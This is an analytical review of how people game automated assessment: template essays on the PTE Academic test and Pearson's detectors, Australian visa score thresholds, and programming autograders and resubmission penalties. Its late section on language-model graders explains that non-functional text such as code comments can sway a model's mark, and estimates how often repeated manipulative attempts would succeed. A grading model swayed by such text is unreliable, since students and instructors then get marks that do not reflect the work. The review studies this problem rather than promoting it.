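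Other reviews also find some benefit. *The effectiveness of automated writing evaluation in EFL/ESL writing* (Ngo and colleagues, 2022) found a benefit of 0.59 over control groups for people writing in a second or foreign language. The figure was 0.98 when measured only as the software users' improvement from start to finish, but that includes the improvement people make in a writing course without the software.

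The most recent review has less encouraging results for new essays. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (Scherer, Graham and Busse, 2026) covered 33 studies published from 2011 to 2024 and found an overall benefit of 0.36, but only a small transfer to new writing tasks. Feedback from ChatGPT had no significant effect, though that result may be out of date because the review stops at 2024 and the models have improved a lot since then.

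Scherer and colleagues also separated spelling and grammar from deeper qualities such as structure, content and coherence. Both improved by 0.31 straight after the training. On later tests the gain in spelling and grammar had vanished (0.02), while the gain in the deeper qualities was 0.54. The guidance hypothesis would explain why the spelling and grammar gain vanished, because a pupil can accept a correction without thinking about it and then struggle when the corrections stop. Reorganising an argument takes more thought, so pupils may retain more of what they learn from it. It's less clear why the deeper gain would have grown, and it may not have, since few studies in this field include delayed tests.

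### A trial in 178 Brazilian schools

Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, point out that two of the earlier experiments on automated feedback used the software's own scores as their main outcome. In those experiments, pupils who had merely learned how to raise the software's scores would have appeared to write better.

Their own trial avoided the problem by using human graders to measure success. It involved about 19,000 final-year students at public schools in the state of Espírito Santo, who were preparing for the essay in ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam. The researchers randomly assigned 55 schools to a platform that scored practice essays and gave feedback automatically, 55 to a version in which people added grades and comments about three days later, and 68 to a control group. Human graders then marked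 the real exam and a separate essay in the same format.

Both versions raised essay scores by about 0.09 standard deviations, or roughly 9 per cent of the gap between public and private schools. This effect is far below the averages in the meta-analyses, but it comes from a much larger trial under ordinary school conditions, where most students were assigned just five essays on the platform. The trial is also some of the best evidence that practice with an automated grader can improve writing as judged by people.

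The students may have gained as much from writing more and talking more with their teachers as from the software's feedback. J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that students in both groups wrote about 30 per cent more practice essays than the control group and discussed about 35 per cent more essays individually with their teachers.

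The pattern of gains supports this. ENEM essays must end with a proposal for dealing with a social problem, and graders mark the proposal separately. That mark rose by 0.14 standard deviations with the fully automatic version, while the marks for language and logical structure, which software could assess more easily, rose by only 0.06. Adding human graders to the platform barely changed the results, and the researchers think teachers probably filled in what the automatic version missed.

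The students had also learned something fairly specific. The researchers had them write a narrative, which the platform didn't teach, and found no significant effect. The data were good enough to rule out even a small decline in narrative writing. The proposal is also the part of the essay most peculiar to this exam, so some of the gain probably came from learning what ENEM graders look for.

Espírito Santo adopted the fully automatic version for its public schools in 2020. J-PAL reports that the state then rose from 11th to first place in national writing rankings. This is weaker evidence than the trial because it has no control group, and other things in the state's schools may have changed over the same years.

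## The PTE Academic English test: memorised templates and their detection

The students in Espírito Santo practised with software, but people marked their exam. Candidates for the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE Academic) have had more reason to study the scoring software, because for most of the test's history it produced almost the whole score. Universities use the test for admissions and governments use it for visas. Pearson (2025) says that more than 3,500 institutions trust the test and that it has 517 test centres. Barrow (2025), in *Test Taker Perspectives*, surveyed 663 people who had taken a trial version for Pearson. Of these, 36 per cent said they wanted to take the test for study and 34 per cent for permanent residency.

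In Australia's skilled migration system, "Competent" English earns no points towards a visa, "Proficient" earns 10 and "Superior" earns 20, according to Cialfo's guide for applicants, *PTE Score for Australia PR*. Until August 2025, Superior required at least 79 out of 90 in each of listening, reading, speaking and writing. Someone with 85 in three skills and 74 in speaking earned 10 points instead of 20, and the obvious response was to retake the test and look for whatever would raise the speaking score.

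### What candidates memorise

In one task, candidates write an essay of 200 to 300 words. In another, they study a picture or chart for 25 seconds and describe it aloud for 40 seconds. In a third, they hear up to 90 seconds of a lecture and summarise it in 40 seconds. Hughes and Clesham (2024) explain in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* that separate engines score the extended writing and speaking tasks. Since the test's launch in 2009, Pearson has also used a "content gatekeeper", a set of rules that gives zero to an answer that is too short, off topic, unintelligible or not in English.

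The test draws on too many questions for anyone to memorise an essay for each. Candidates can instead memorise a template, which is a fixed text with slots for the topic. Hughes and Clesham reproduce one that begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology" and has four slots in its opening paragraph. Templates typically contain advanced vocabulary, linking phrases, varied sentences and few errors, so they supply much of what an essay-scoring engine measures before the candidate has written anything original.

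The spoken templates are cruder. One opens with "I have a beautiful picture in front of me" and then lists colours and numbers. Some candidates choose the colours in advance, whether or not they appear in the picture. Hughes and Clesham say that answers like this don't score particularly well. The gatekeeper caught basic templates, but later ones could look relevant to almost any topic. The same essay templates circulate for other English tests, so machine scoring can't be the only reason people use them.

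It's hard to say how many candidates use memorised templates. Hughes and Clesham write that most prepare in good faith. However, when Pearson had readers check 4,000 exam answers, they found templates in most of them, though Samant and colleagues don't say how Pearson chose those answers.

### What repeat candidates learned

Language testers call the effect of a test on teaching and preparation washback. *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation* (Zou, Zheng and Wang, 2025) uses the psychologist Samuel Messick's classification of test preparation, which puts removing obstacles, such as nerves or an unfamiliar task, between learning English and gaming the test. A candidate who has only got used to the format may have learned no English between two sittings, yet the second score is more accurate than the first. So a large gain from coaching doesn't necessarily mean that the final score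 is too high.

Knoch, Huisman and colleagues (2020), in *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices*, interviewed 60 people who had taken PTE Academic more than once. The candidates changed their methods from one sitting to the next, depending on their results. Significant gains were most common in speaking, where some of the strategies had nothing to do with English. According to Zou and colleagues' summary, many candidates worked on fluency and pronunciation, often because a coach or a high-scoring friend had suggested that faster speech scored better. Many also practised by talking to voice recognition systems such as Google's, to get an idea of how machine scoring works. (This isn't obviously a bad way to practise, since a word that the software mishears may be one that a person would mishear too.)

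The interviews can't show how much of the gain in speaking was real. Some of it may have been luck. In Hughes and Clesham (2025), *Establishing score concordance between the enhanced PTE Academic and IELTS Academic*, Pearson puts the standard error of a speaking score at 5.75 points for the current version. If a candidate's ability stays the same, the difference between two sittings has a standard error of

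√2 × 5.75 ≈ 8.1

so about one such candidate in six would gain eight points or more by chance. People also tend to retake a test after a bad day, which makes a rise likelier still. An earlier study by Ma, which Zou and colleagues describe, followed 25 students at a Beijing coaching centre across two sittings about six months apart. It found only small gains, in listening and writing.

Zou and colleagues interviewed ten Chinese candidates who wanted to study in Britain. Candidates reported raising their speaking scores by talking without pauses and changing their voice quality, and memorising templates was common. One said that "you can score really high in speaking" without being a strong speaker, because teachers concentrate on reading a passage aloud smoothly. But another gave up on PTE and took the Duolingo test because she couldn't fix her pronunciation, so the tricks evidently don't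 work for everyone.

Pearson's researchers think some of the coaching rests on false beliefs about the grader. Hughes and Clesham's 2024 paper describes candidates who repeat only part of a sentence, because they believe the rest is just a chance to make mistakes, and others who pad their answers to avoid any silence. Some imitate a British accent, talk like a robot or speak unnaturally fast. If the researchers are right, someone who practises talking like a robot learns neither English nor what the grader rewards. But the paper reports no experiment showing that the tricks fail, and Knoch's candidates had followed the same advice to speak faster.

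Candidates who can't find out how the scoring works will rely on rumour. Zou and colleagues suggest making the algorithms partly transparent to candidates. *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* (Martin, 2026) reports that speakers at a Pearson admissions summit said universities should expect openness about how AI works in a test. More openness would correct false beliefs about the scoring, but coaches would also learn which tricks are worth teaching.

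### Detecting templates

In 2022 Pearson introduced software that gives each essay, picture description and lecture summary a "gaming score" from 0 to 1. The score depends on how closely the answer resembles known templates, how much original content it has and how coherent it is. An answer scoring above a set threshold gets zero marks. Pearson trained the software to predict the judgments of human raters, who count an answer as gamed if a large part of it is memorised and the rest doesn't adequately address the question.

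To check the software, two raters independently read 2,000 essays without seeing the gaming scores. They agreed on 1,530, and the software had flagged 16 that both had cleared. Pearson then reviewed those 16, found a lot of template text in every one, and concluded that the software had flagged them correctly. On 1,000 spoken answers, the raters agreed on 823, and the software hadn't flagged any that both had cleared.

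Hughes and Clesham give the false-positive rate for essays as 1.04 per cent (16 out of 1,530). But the 1,530 include essays that both raters thought were gamed, and those can't be false positives. The usual calculation divides by the number of essays that both raters cleared. If they cleared half of the 1,530, the rate would be 16/765, or 2.1 per cent. The figure also leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, where unfair flags are most likely. Pearson rechecked the essays where the software seemed too harsh but none that it might have missed, so the recheck could only lower the software's measured error rate. The true rate is probably still low, but a zero on the essay could lead to someone being refused a visa.

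Hughes and Clesham don't report how many templated answers the software missed, but Samant and colleagues do for a version of the essay detector. That version starts from a list of known templates, cut into shorter passages because candidates mix and match them. It moves along the essay a few words at a time and looks for near matches, so changing a letter or two doesn't hide a borrowed phrase. It also looks for near matches to the question, since copying the question isn't original writing either. It counts the remaining text as authentic.

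Suppose an essay has 250 words, of which 190 match templates and 20 repeat the question. That leaves 40 authentic words, or 16 per cent. The detector feeds six numbers of this kind into a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model uses only these numbers, not the essay's wording, so Pearson can add a new template to the list without retraining the model.

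Samant and colleagues had 319 essays that readers had labelled as having little or no templating, some, or a significant amount. They trained the model on 213 and tested it on the other 106. It flagged 32 of the 55 test essays with significant templating (58 per cent) and none of the other 51. With so few essays, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Some of the missed essays had less template text than those the model classified with high confidence, and others used templates that weren't on the list.

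The model's 58 per cent can be compared roughly with human performance, because Pearson's readers labelled 4,000 answers twice. On the second reading, they flagged 84 per cent of the answers flagged on the first, but also 39 per cent of those cleared on the first. So human readers seem to catch more templates than the model, but also to accuse test-takers far more readily. The comparison is loose because the readers were looking for any templating, while the model was meant to flag only heavy use. Still, it helps to explain why Pearson set the detector to be cautious. Flagging everything that a suspicious reader might flag would have given zeros to many answers that another reader would have passed.

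### New templates for old

After Pearson released its first detector, the share of answers it flagged steadily fell. Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had stopped using templates. They looked at recent answers and social media and found that candidates had switched to new ones. People on forums were saying that the "algorithm had changed".

Pearson added templates from the internet to its list and developed ways to discover others automatically. Hughes and Clesham describe software that compares very large numbers of answers and finds passages that many of them share. Detections jumped with each new model, then declined as word spread and coaches changed their templates. Samant and colleagues removed the percentages and dates from their graph to protect company information, so outsiders can't tell how quickly candidates adapt or whether Pearson is catching up with them.

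A detector that works from a list will always lag behind new templates, because Pearson can't find a template until people are using it. It should also do worst against templates that few people share. A coach who wrote a new one for each small class would give the software little to match.

Some of the coaching has improved. Samant and colleagues report that online videos increasingly warn that a template won't earn a high score by itself. The videos advise candidates to address the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid errors in what they add. Coaching companies have changed their advertising too. Vision Language Experts' *PTE Templates* says the scoring now emphasises authenticity and relevance. E2Language's *PTE Updates and Enhancements 2025* offers to teach speaking through "language skills – not templates".

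This is encouraging because it suggests that fixing a blind spot can change what people practise. But no one has measured how many candidates follow the new advice, and those who do are still using a template, with longer phrases in its gaps. Even so, each original word a candidate adds makes the detector less likely to flag the essay, and if those words must also be correct and relevant, the candidate needs some English to write them.

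### Human raters return

In 2024 Pearson added human raters to score the content of the picture descriptions and lecture summaries alongside the machine. Each rater sees a label showing whether the detector found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If the rater and the machine disagree about the content score, a senior rater decides.

The labels help raters with templates they haven't seen before. But they also make the human check less independent, because a rater who sees "significant evidence of gaming" may mark the answer down without examining it closely. Pearson's trial of the new system doesn't show how large this effect is, because the raters in the trial didn't see the labels.

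That trial scored 998 people's speaking both with and without the human raters, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.95. Hughes and Clesham say that the extra check won't affect candidates who don't rely on memorised answers, but the correlation doesn't establish this. Speaking scores have a standard deviation of about 18 points. If that holds for both sets, a correlation of 0.95 leaves differences between them with a standard deviation of

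18 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 5.7

or nearly six points, enough to move some people across a visa threshold. The two sets also had the machine's pronunciation and fluency marks in common, which pushes the correlation up. And the people in a field trial had much less reason to use templates than people applying for a visa.

In August 2025 Pearson extended human marking of content to seven of the test's 22 question types, including the essay. Two of the seven are new speaking tasks, in which candidates respond to an everyday situation or summarise a group discussion. Hughes and Clesham had argued that the field needed tasks that are harder to prepare for with memorised text, though they expected determined candidates to learn to game new tasks in time.

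Human raters still don't mark pronunciation or fluency. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* presents this as a reassurance that no person will judge a candidate's accent. That is an advantage, and 81 per cent of the people in Barrow's survey thought AI scoring was more objective than human scoring. But many of the tricks that candidates described to researchers, such as talking fast, never pausing and changing their voice, are aimed at the pronunciation and fluency marks. Human review makes it harder to score well with an irrelevant answer, but does little about a strange way of speaking that the machine scores highly.

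### Evidence from outside Pearson

All the evidence about how well the detectors work comes from people who worked at Pearson at the time. The research on candidates is more independent, but not entirely. Knoch and colleagues were at the University of Melbourne, but Pearson funded their study, and Pearson's Rose Clesham edited the report behind it, *Test preparation practices and their links to score gains* (Knoch, Huisman and colleagues, 2018). The University of Melbourne dates the project to 2017 and 2018, so it can't show how candidates responded to the detector. Zou and colleagues, at the University of Southampton, talked to only ten people.

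The main outside evidence on PTE scores comes from the organisations behind IELTS, a rival test in which a human examiner interviews the candidate. *Investigating the relationship between IELTS and PTE-Academic* (edited by Saville, O'Sullivan and Clark, 2021) contains two studies, one of which used the scores of 523 people who had taken both tests within 90 days of each other. Overall scores correlated at about 0.70, but the two speaking scores were only very weakly related.

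Gaming would produce a weak relationship, since a candidate who has learned to score well with the software wouldn't impress an examiner in the same way. A real difference between the tests would also produce one. Repeating sentences and describing charts to a computer isn't much like holding a conversation, and the other study in the volume found that the two tests assess speaking very differently. The sample also contained few weaker candidates, which tends to lower correlations.

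In 2025, Pearson published its own comparison of scores from 1,522 people who took both IELTS and the updated PTE. Their speaking scores on the two tests correlated at 0.60. The improvement might mean that the detector and the human raters had reduced gaming, but Pearson had also added the new tasks and recruited people with a wider range of ability, and the participants' PTE results didn't count towards a visa.

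### Australia's new thresholds

On 7 August 2025, Australia changed the PTE scores it requires. The top band went from 79 in every skill to 69 in listening, 70 in reading, 85 in writing and 88 in speaking, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Superior English* page. At first sight, this seems to be an official admission that PTE's speaking and writing scores had been too generous, since a government would have good reason to require higher scores in those two skills if coaching had inflated them.

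The new numbers come from Pearson's study comparing PTE with IELTS. All 16 skill thresholds for the four bands from Vocational to Superior are the lowest PTE scores that the study matched to IELTS 5, 6, 7 and 8. The study matched scores by rank, so if, for example, 7 per cent of people reach an 8 in IELTS speaking, the equivalent PTE score is roughly the one that 7 per cent reach.

| Skill | Old PTE threshold | New PTE threshold | People in the study with IELTS 8 or higher | IELTS equivalent of PTE 79 |
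|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 79 | 69 | 33% | 8.5 |
| Reading | 79 | 70 | 22% | 8.5 |
| Writing | 79 | 85 | 1% | 7.5 |
| Speaking | 79 | 88 | 7% | 7.0 |

IELTS examiners rarely give an 8 for speaking or writing, while an 8 in listening is fairly common. A flat 79 was therefore harder to get than an IELTS 8 in listening and reading, and easier in speaking and writing. An overall 79 is still the lowest PTE score that matches an overall 8 on IELTS, so the department seems to have applied the overall figure to each part, probably because Pearson's earlier studies published equivalents only for overall scores.

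The changes to other tests also suggest that the scales had never matched. For the Cambridge C1 Advanced test, Superior used to require 200 in every skill, and now requires 186 in listening, 190 in reading, 210 in writing and 208 in speaking. Human examiners conduct and mark that speaking test, so its threshold can't have gone up because candidates were fooling a machine. The TOEFL thresholds also fell for listening and reading and rose for speaking.

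The changes in the lower bands also suggest that templates were not the reason for the new requirements. According to Pearson's *New DHA visa requirements for PTE Academic*, the speaking score needed for Vocational English fell from 36 to 24, and the writing score from 36 to 29. Samant and colleagues describe templates as a tool of low-skill candidates, so if templates had been behind the changes, the required scores should have risen most near the bottom of the scale instead of falling.

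The Assistant Minister for Immigration's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) attributes the new scores to a tender process that began in July 2022, and says the test providers confirmed the figures. It doesn't mention gaming or inflated scores. Pearson stresses that the department makes its own decisions, and estimates that almost 90 per cent of the people in its study would stay in the same band or move up.

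Mismatched scales are thus enough to explain the new thresholds, but the old scores may still have been inflated. The comparison used a new version of the test, with human raters and little incentive to cheat, so it provides almost no evidence of what a 79 in speaking meant for a well-coached visa applicant in 2019. In their 2025 summary, Hughes and Clesham report that the relationship between overall PTE and IELTS scores has hardly changed since Pearson's first study, which is evidence against a large general inflation. But Saville and colleagues thought that Pearson's 2020 update had changed the original table significantly, and scores in one skill could rise without much change in the overall score.

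The new writing threshold is also based on very few people, because only 17 of the 1,522 got an 8 or higher in IELTS writing. The speaking threshold is a problem because candidates for the top band must now score at least 88 out of a maximum of 90, and the machine alone still marks pronunciation and fluency.

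## Programming courses: students and automatic tests

PTE candidates pay for each attempt and have to guess what raises their score. Programming students often get a score within seconds, and many courses let them resubmit as often as they like. An autograder runs the student's program and checks what it does, so polished wording doesn't raise the score. Employers use the same kind of software to mark job applicants' coding tests.

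### Visible and hidden tests

Autograders usually run unit tests, each of which checks one part of a program. Instructors write the tests in advance, and students get the output as feedback (*A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems*, 2025).

Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value or, if the list has an even number of values, the average of the middle two. A student submits this:

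```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The two visible tests use the lists [7] and [3, 1, 2]. The function returns 7 and 2, both correct, so the student sees a perfect score. A hidden test uses [1, 2, 3, 4], for which the function returns 3 instead of 2.5 because the student didn't handle lists of even length. This is probably an honest mistake. A program that only stored the answers to the two visible tests would also fail the hidden one.

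*Coding Competency and Confidence to Prepare for Opportunity* (Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay, 2025) describes an autograder for mechanical engineering students at Texas A&M University. In one assignment, students write a function that finds where an equation equals zero. The tests check that the function accepts the right inputs, finds known solutions to within a small tolerance, and gives a useful error message when something goes wrong. The instructor decides how many points each test is worth and whether students can see it. The hidden share grows during the course, and by the end there is no autograder, much as the hoops gradually disappeared in one of the Tuskegee flight experiments. Six students out of 177 answered one of the course's two surveys and ten answered the other, so there is no good evidence on whether this worked.

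The Texas autograder also rejected some correct programs because of small rounding differences or an unexpected method. Teaching assistants then marked those programs by hand.

If a course hides its tests but reports the score after every submission, a student with enough attempts can work out what the tests check. If the course withholds the score until after the deadline, the tests work as a held-out measure of the program. But they still can't show whether the student could write a different program, or find a mistake without being told there is one.

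### Letting the grader do the debugging

At the University of California, Berkeley, students in introductory courses could run the autograder on their own computers. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) reports that this led many to run it after every small change to their code. They may get further this way, but they may also become more dependent on the feedback. Several courses therefore tried limiting how many times students could run it in a given period.

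An invented example shows why trial and error pays. A student has written a loop that gives the wrong answer. She isn't sure whether it should start at 0 or 1, whether it should stop at the last item or the one before, or whether a comparison should be "less than" or "less than or equal to". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. If exactly one of them passes and she tries them in random order, she will need

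(1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5

attempts on average. She ends up with a working program and may have no idea why it works.

It's debatable whether this counts as gaming. Professional programmers run tests all the time and use the failures as a guide. But they usually have to write the tests themselves, and a student can skip that work if the autograder is always available.

Only some students seem to work like this. Karavirta, Korhonen and Malmi (2006), in *On the use of resubmissions in automatic assessment systems*, used clustering to group students by how they resubmitted work and how many points they got. They concluded that a small minority were at risk of using resubmission inefficiently, some of them hardly thinking between attempts. They also note that not all resubmissions are bad. Chen and Ward, in *Clustering Students Using Pre-Midterm Behaviour Data and Predict Their Exam Performance*, later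 sorted students at the University of Waterloo into three groups. Early submitters tended to score well and late submitters badly, while the group with the most submissions had mixed results. So a large number of submissions by itself is a poor sign that a student is struggling.

The clearest link between this kind of behaviour and poor learning comes from tutoring software, which guides a student through a problem step by step and offers hints. In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described how school pupils used such software in mathematics lessons. Some pupils entered answers until the software accepted one, or clicked quickly through the hints until the last one gave the answer. Baker called this "gaming the system". On a separate later test, pupils who often gamed the system scored substantially lower than pupils who never did, even after accounting for what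 they knew at the start. Chatting and other ways of wasting time were much less strongly linked to poor results.

This doesn't prove that gaming caused the poor results, since a pupil who is lost has more reason to guess. Baker's group also found pupils who gamed and still did well on the test. They may have gamed only on steps they already understood, skipping busywork. The group later gave pupils extra exercises on the material they had bypassed. Pupils gamed less with this version, and those who did many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming pupils usually had. This fits the idea that the harm comes from missing the practice.

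### Making submissions costly

A third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia kept each team's best grade, so submitting carried no risk. The instructors thought students were using the autograder instead of their own tests. In *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY* (2021), Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues write that such students "are learning the grader, not learning the concepts".

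The instructors introduced a penalty for any submission that scored lower than the one before. They permanently deducted half of the drop from the final grade, so a pair of students who went from 89 to 87 could get at most 99. They forgave each pair's worst drop. They also told students to think of each submission as releasing software to a client, who would be unhappy if something that used to work broke.

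Baniassad and colleagues compared 163 pairs from the semester before the change with 137 pairs from the semester after it, on the same assignment with the same 42 tests:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Submissions that lowered the grade | 8.5% | 2% |
| Pairs whose grade fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

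Some of the fall in submissions may not reflect a change in how students worked. In the first semester, the researchers had to count every upload of code, including those partners made just to share work with each other. Once uploads could lower their marks, pairs had good reason to keep unfinished work elsewhere. The course also dropped its twelve-hour wait between grade requests, stopped giving marks for how thoroughly students tested their code, and provided some basic tests to show whether a program would run at all.

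Students did report working differently. Almost all answered an open question about whether the penalty had changed their approach. About two thirds said they were more careful, and a third that they tested more. A fifth mentioned stress. The researchers couldn't check the quality of the students' tests, because many students stopped handing them in once the tests no longer earned marks.

The drop in the mean grade deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Twelve pairs said they stopped at 90 to 95 per cent because trying for more was too risky, and one missed the deadline because its members had waited too long. Suppose that each of the twelve lost a full ten points, and that the late pair would otherwise have got the median grade of 97 but got zero. Over 137 pairs, that would lower the mean by

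(12 × 10 + 97) / 137 ≈ 1.6 points

The penalties themselves averaged about 1.5 points. Together these explain at most about three of the ten points. The median hardly moved, so most of the rest must have come from pairs in the lower half of the class.

Baniassad and colleagues suspect that the earlier grades were inflated and that the new ones are closer to what students really understood, though they call this conjecture. Their guess is reasonable, but the weaker pairs may also have needed the feedback, and done worse work or learned less without it. An exam that both classes took without the autograder could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't use one.

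A computer architecture course at the University of Illinois tried a milder rule. Students had been allowed one submission for full credit every twelve hours. The next semester, they got two submissions for full credit, and each further attempt was worth less. Butler and Herman (2023), in *First Try, No (Autograder) Warm Up*, measured how often students' first submissions were completely correct. On the second, harder half of one assignment, the share rose from 53 to 76 per cent. It rose significantly on seven of the 16 pieces of work compared, six of which were the harder halves of assignments. A small bonus for correct work a day early may also have contributed.

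This suggests that students can find more of their own mistakes if they have a reason to. It doesn't show that they got better at finding them, since they may have just done more of the checking they already knew how to do. Comparing the two semesters' quiz and final exam results, which made up 65 per cent of the course mark, would have been informative, but the study considered only the programming assignments and students' opinions.

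At the start of the semester with the new rule, 166 of the 248 students surveyed said they preferred the old rule. Many expected the new one to make them start earlier, often to get as many full-credit attempts as possible. Students commonly described the autograder's feedback as part of their testing.

Another option is to release feedback only on certain dates. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) compared two years of a course with more than 900 students in each. In the first year, students could get feedback at two optional deadlines before the final one. In the second year, they got it immediately during the last five days, but lost 10 per cent for each submission of a task after the second. Students submitted at different times under the two schemes, most noticeably the weaker students.

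Rules like these don't always have the effect the instructor wants. Leinonen and colleagues describe a course that gave students an energy bar like those in mobile games. Each submission used up some energy, which slowly came back. The bar was meant to make students start early, but they just submitted less.

### Evidence in favour of immediate feedback

*Studying The Impact Of Auto-Graders Giving Immediate Feedback In Programming Assignments* (Mitra, 2023) directly tested whether students come to depend on automatic feedback. Mitra, an instructor at Stony Brook University, examined how immediate feedback affects students' ability to write correct programs and to test them. Students used the feedback but still learned to test their programs themselves. Mitra also concludes that the feedback helped students learn more effectively and gain confidence, especially women and others from underrepresented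 groups.

The second study in favour of feedback is larger but less direct. In *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts*, Zhang, Burte and colleagues (2025) followed 199 students learning Python at five American community colleges. Each submission got its own feedback page, so the researchers could see whether the student had opened it. Students made 66 submissions on average and never opened 28 per cent of the pages.

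Students who checked feedback more often got higher scores on their projects, with a correlation of 0.27. This could be because they worked harder, since the correlation between scores and hours spent was slightly higher, at 0.34. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after a submission that fell short of full marks. The next attempt scored higher 38.5 per cent of the time if the student had opened the feedback, compared with 33.8 per cent if they hadn't.

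The gap of nearly five points is statistically significant, but the test treats submissions as independent, even though a single student may have contributed dozens. Students who open the feedback may also be more conscientious, which would exaggerate its benefit. But a student who has already spotted a typing mistake doesn't need to open the feedback and will probably do better next time anyway, which would make it look less useful than it is.

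A larger problem is that the autograder that gave the feedback also produced all these scores. If it reports that a program fails on an empty list and the student fixes that, the score goes up whether the student has learned to think about empty lists or has only patched one line. The study shows that students can use the feedback to satisfy the grader, but without a separate test it can't show what they learned. The researchers also left out students who dropped the course, whom the feedback may have helped least.

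Zhang and colleagues cite Mitra's study as an example of research in which students with automatic feedback did not improve on post-tests or later assignments. Together with Mitra's own conclusion about testing skills, this suggests that the feedback neither harmed independent work nor measurably improved it. That would be mildly reassuring, but it would fit less well with the claim that students learned more effectively.

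Baniassad and colleagues show that many students will rely on an autograder if there is no penalty for doing so, and Mitra's results suggest that students who use one can still learn to test. Both could easily be true in the same class, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. None of this research found a drop in skill on a test outside the autograder, so the belief that autograders leave students unable to debug rests mostly on what instructors have seen and what students say about themselves.

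### When the grader is wrong

An autograder with weak tests will sometimes pass a program that doesn't work, as with the median function. A study at the University of Illinois shows how this kind of mistake can affect a student. Students read a few lines of Python and explained in plain English what the code does. The course's grader was a simple statistical model based on the words and pairs of words in the answer. It was right about 87 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the teaching assistants.

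Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, had students from the course answer six or eight practice questions. To produce more errors, they arranged for two of the questions always to be marked right and two always wrong, whatever the student wrote. After each answer, students saw the mark and some model answers. They then answered slightly changed versions of the same questions with no feedback, for a small bonus payment, and the researchers judged those answers themselves. The analysis covered 29 students who talked to an interviewer as they worked and 36 who did the task alone as an online survey. These are the estimated chances of getting the changed question right:

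| Practice answer | Interview | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, marked wrong | 40% | 37% |
| Wrong, marked right | 29% | 16% |
| Right, marked right | 67% | 67% |
| Right, marked wrong | 62% | 36% |

Students clearly learned less when the grader marked their wrong answers right. In the survey, these students were less than half as likely to get the next version right as those whose wrong answers were marked wrong. They spent less time on the feedback, though the model answers on the screen would have shown them the mistake. Even when they did look, they seemed reluctant to see it. In the interviews, students recognised a wrong answer as wrong about 73 per cent of the time if the grader had marked it wrong, but only 37 per cent if it had marked it right. Some said their answer was similar to the model answer when it meant something different.

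In the survey, stronger students (those expecting an A) noticed 18 per cent of their undeserved marks, while the others noticed 28 per cent. The stronger students may have noticed fewer because they were more confident in their answers.

The harm from wrongly rejected answers is less certain, because it appeared only in the survey and the evidence there is just 19 answers. It was also a different kind of harm. Across both groups, 23 follow-up answers were wrong after the grader had rejected a correct practice answer, but in 22 of them the student still understood the code. Most had changed their wording and become too vague. After being marked wrong, one student falsely concluded that the grader didn't need answers to say which list the code used, and then got the next question wrong for leaving out that kind of detail.

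Li and colleagues couldn't randomly assign students to write wrong answers, so they adjusted statistically for differences between students and between questions. The follow-up came within the same session, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. But the outcome measure didn't depend on the autograder, and none of the students was trying to game it. The study is good evidence that students can learn a grader's mistakes.

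A more accurate grader would mislead students less often, but each remaining error might do more damage because students who trust the grader have even less reason to check.

### Language models as graders

A language model can mark things that tests can't, such as whether a program is easy to read, or whether one that crashes was nearly right. It can also explain a mistake in words, where a unit test may only report that the answer should have been 2.5. But because a language model reads the program's text, including any comments the student has added, text that doesn't affect how the program works can still influence the mark. Unit tests avoid this because they respond only to what a program does when it runs.

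The short-answer experiments from the earlier discussion of essay engines show that this weakness varies a lot between graders. But they used different fake answers, so they can't show whether graders are becoming harder to manipulate.

Even a high rejection rate may not be enough in a course with unlimited resubmissions. Suppose that a grader rejects 90 per cent of manipulative answers, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

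1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a grader that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again. But a student who sees a mark after each attempt can learn from the failures, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

The short-answer results come from laboratory studies in which researchers or software wrote the answers, so they show only what is possible. Nobody seems to have measured how often students try to manipulate a language model that marks their coursework, or whether those who try learn less. The keyword strings on Edgenuity are evidence that children will exploit a grader once they know its rule, but that rule was much simpler and easier to discover than the way a language model marks.

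*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* found that how well a language model agrees with human markers also depends on the wording of its instructions. This could happen with the median function. A model told to check whether the program meets the specification should fail it, but a model told to give credit for a sound approach should award most of the marks, since sorting the list and taking the middle is the right idea. Both ways of marking are reasonable, but a student who practises under the second may not realise that the program is wrong.

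Changes to the wording of the grading prompt can also make students seem to have improved or got worse. If a teacher rewrites the prompt in the middle of a term and the average mark rises by five points, the students may have learned nothing new. To check for this, a course can have the model mark the same batch of old programs before and after each change. It can also use unit tests to decide whether a program works and use the language model only for comments on style and explanation, so that persuasive text can't turn a failing program into a passing one.

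Language models have also changed what an autograder's score means when the grader is an ordinary set of tests. Most of the classroom data described here date from before students had capable coding assistants. A student can now give the whole assignment to one and submit a program that passes every test, visible and hidden. Limits on resubmission don't prevent this and may make it more tempting. A correct first submission, which in Butler and Herman's study was a sign that the student had checked the work carefully, could now equally be a sign that the student didn't write the program.

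## Coding interviews and hiring assessed by AI

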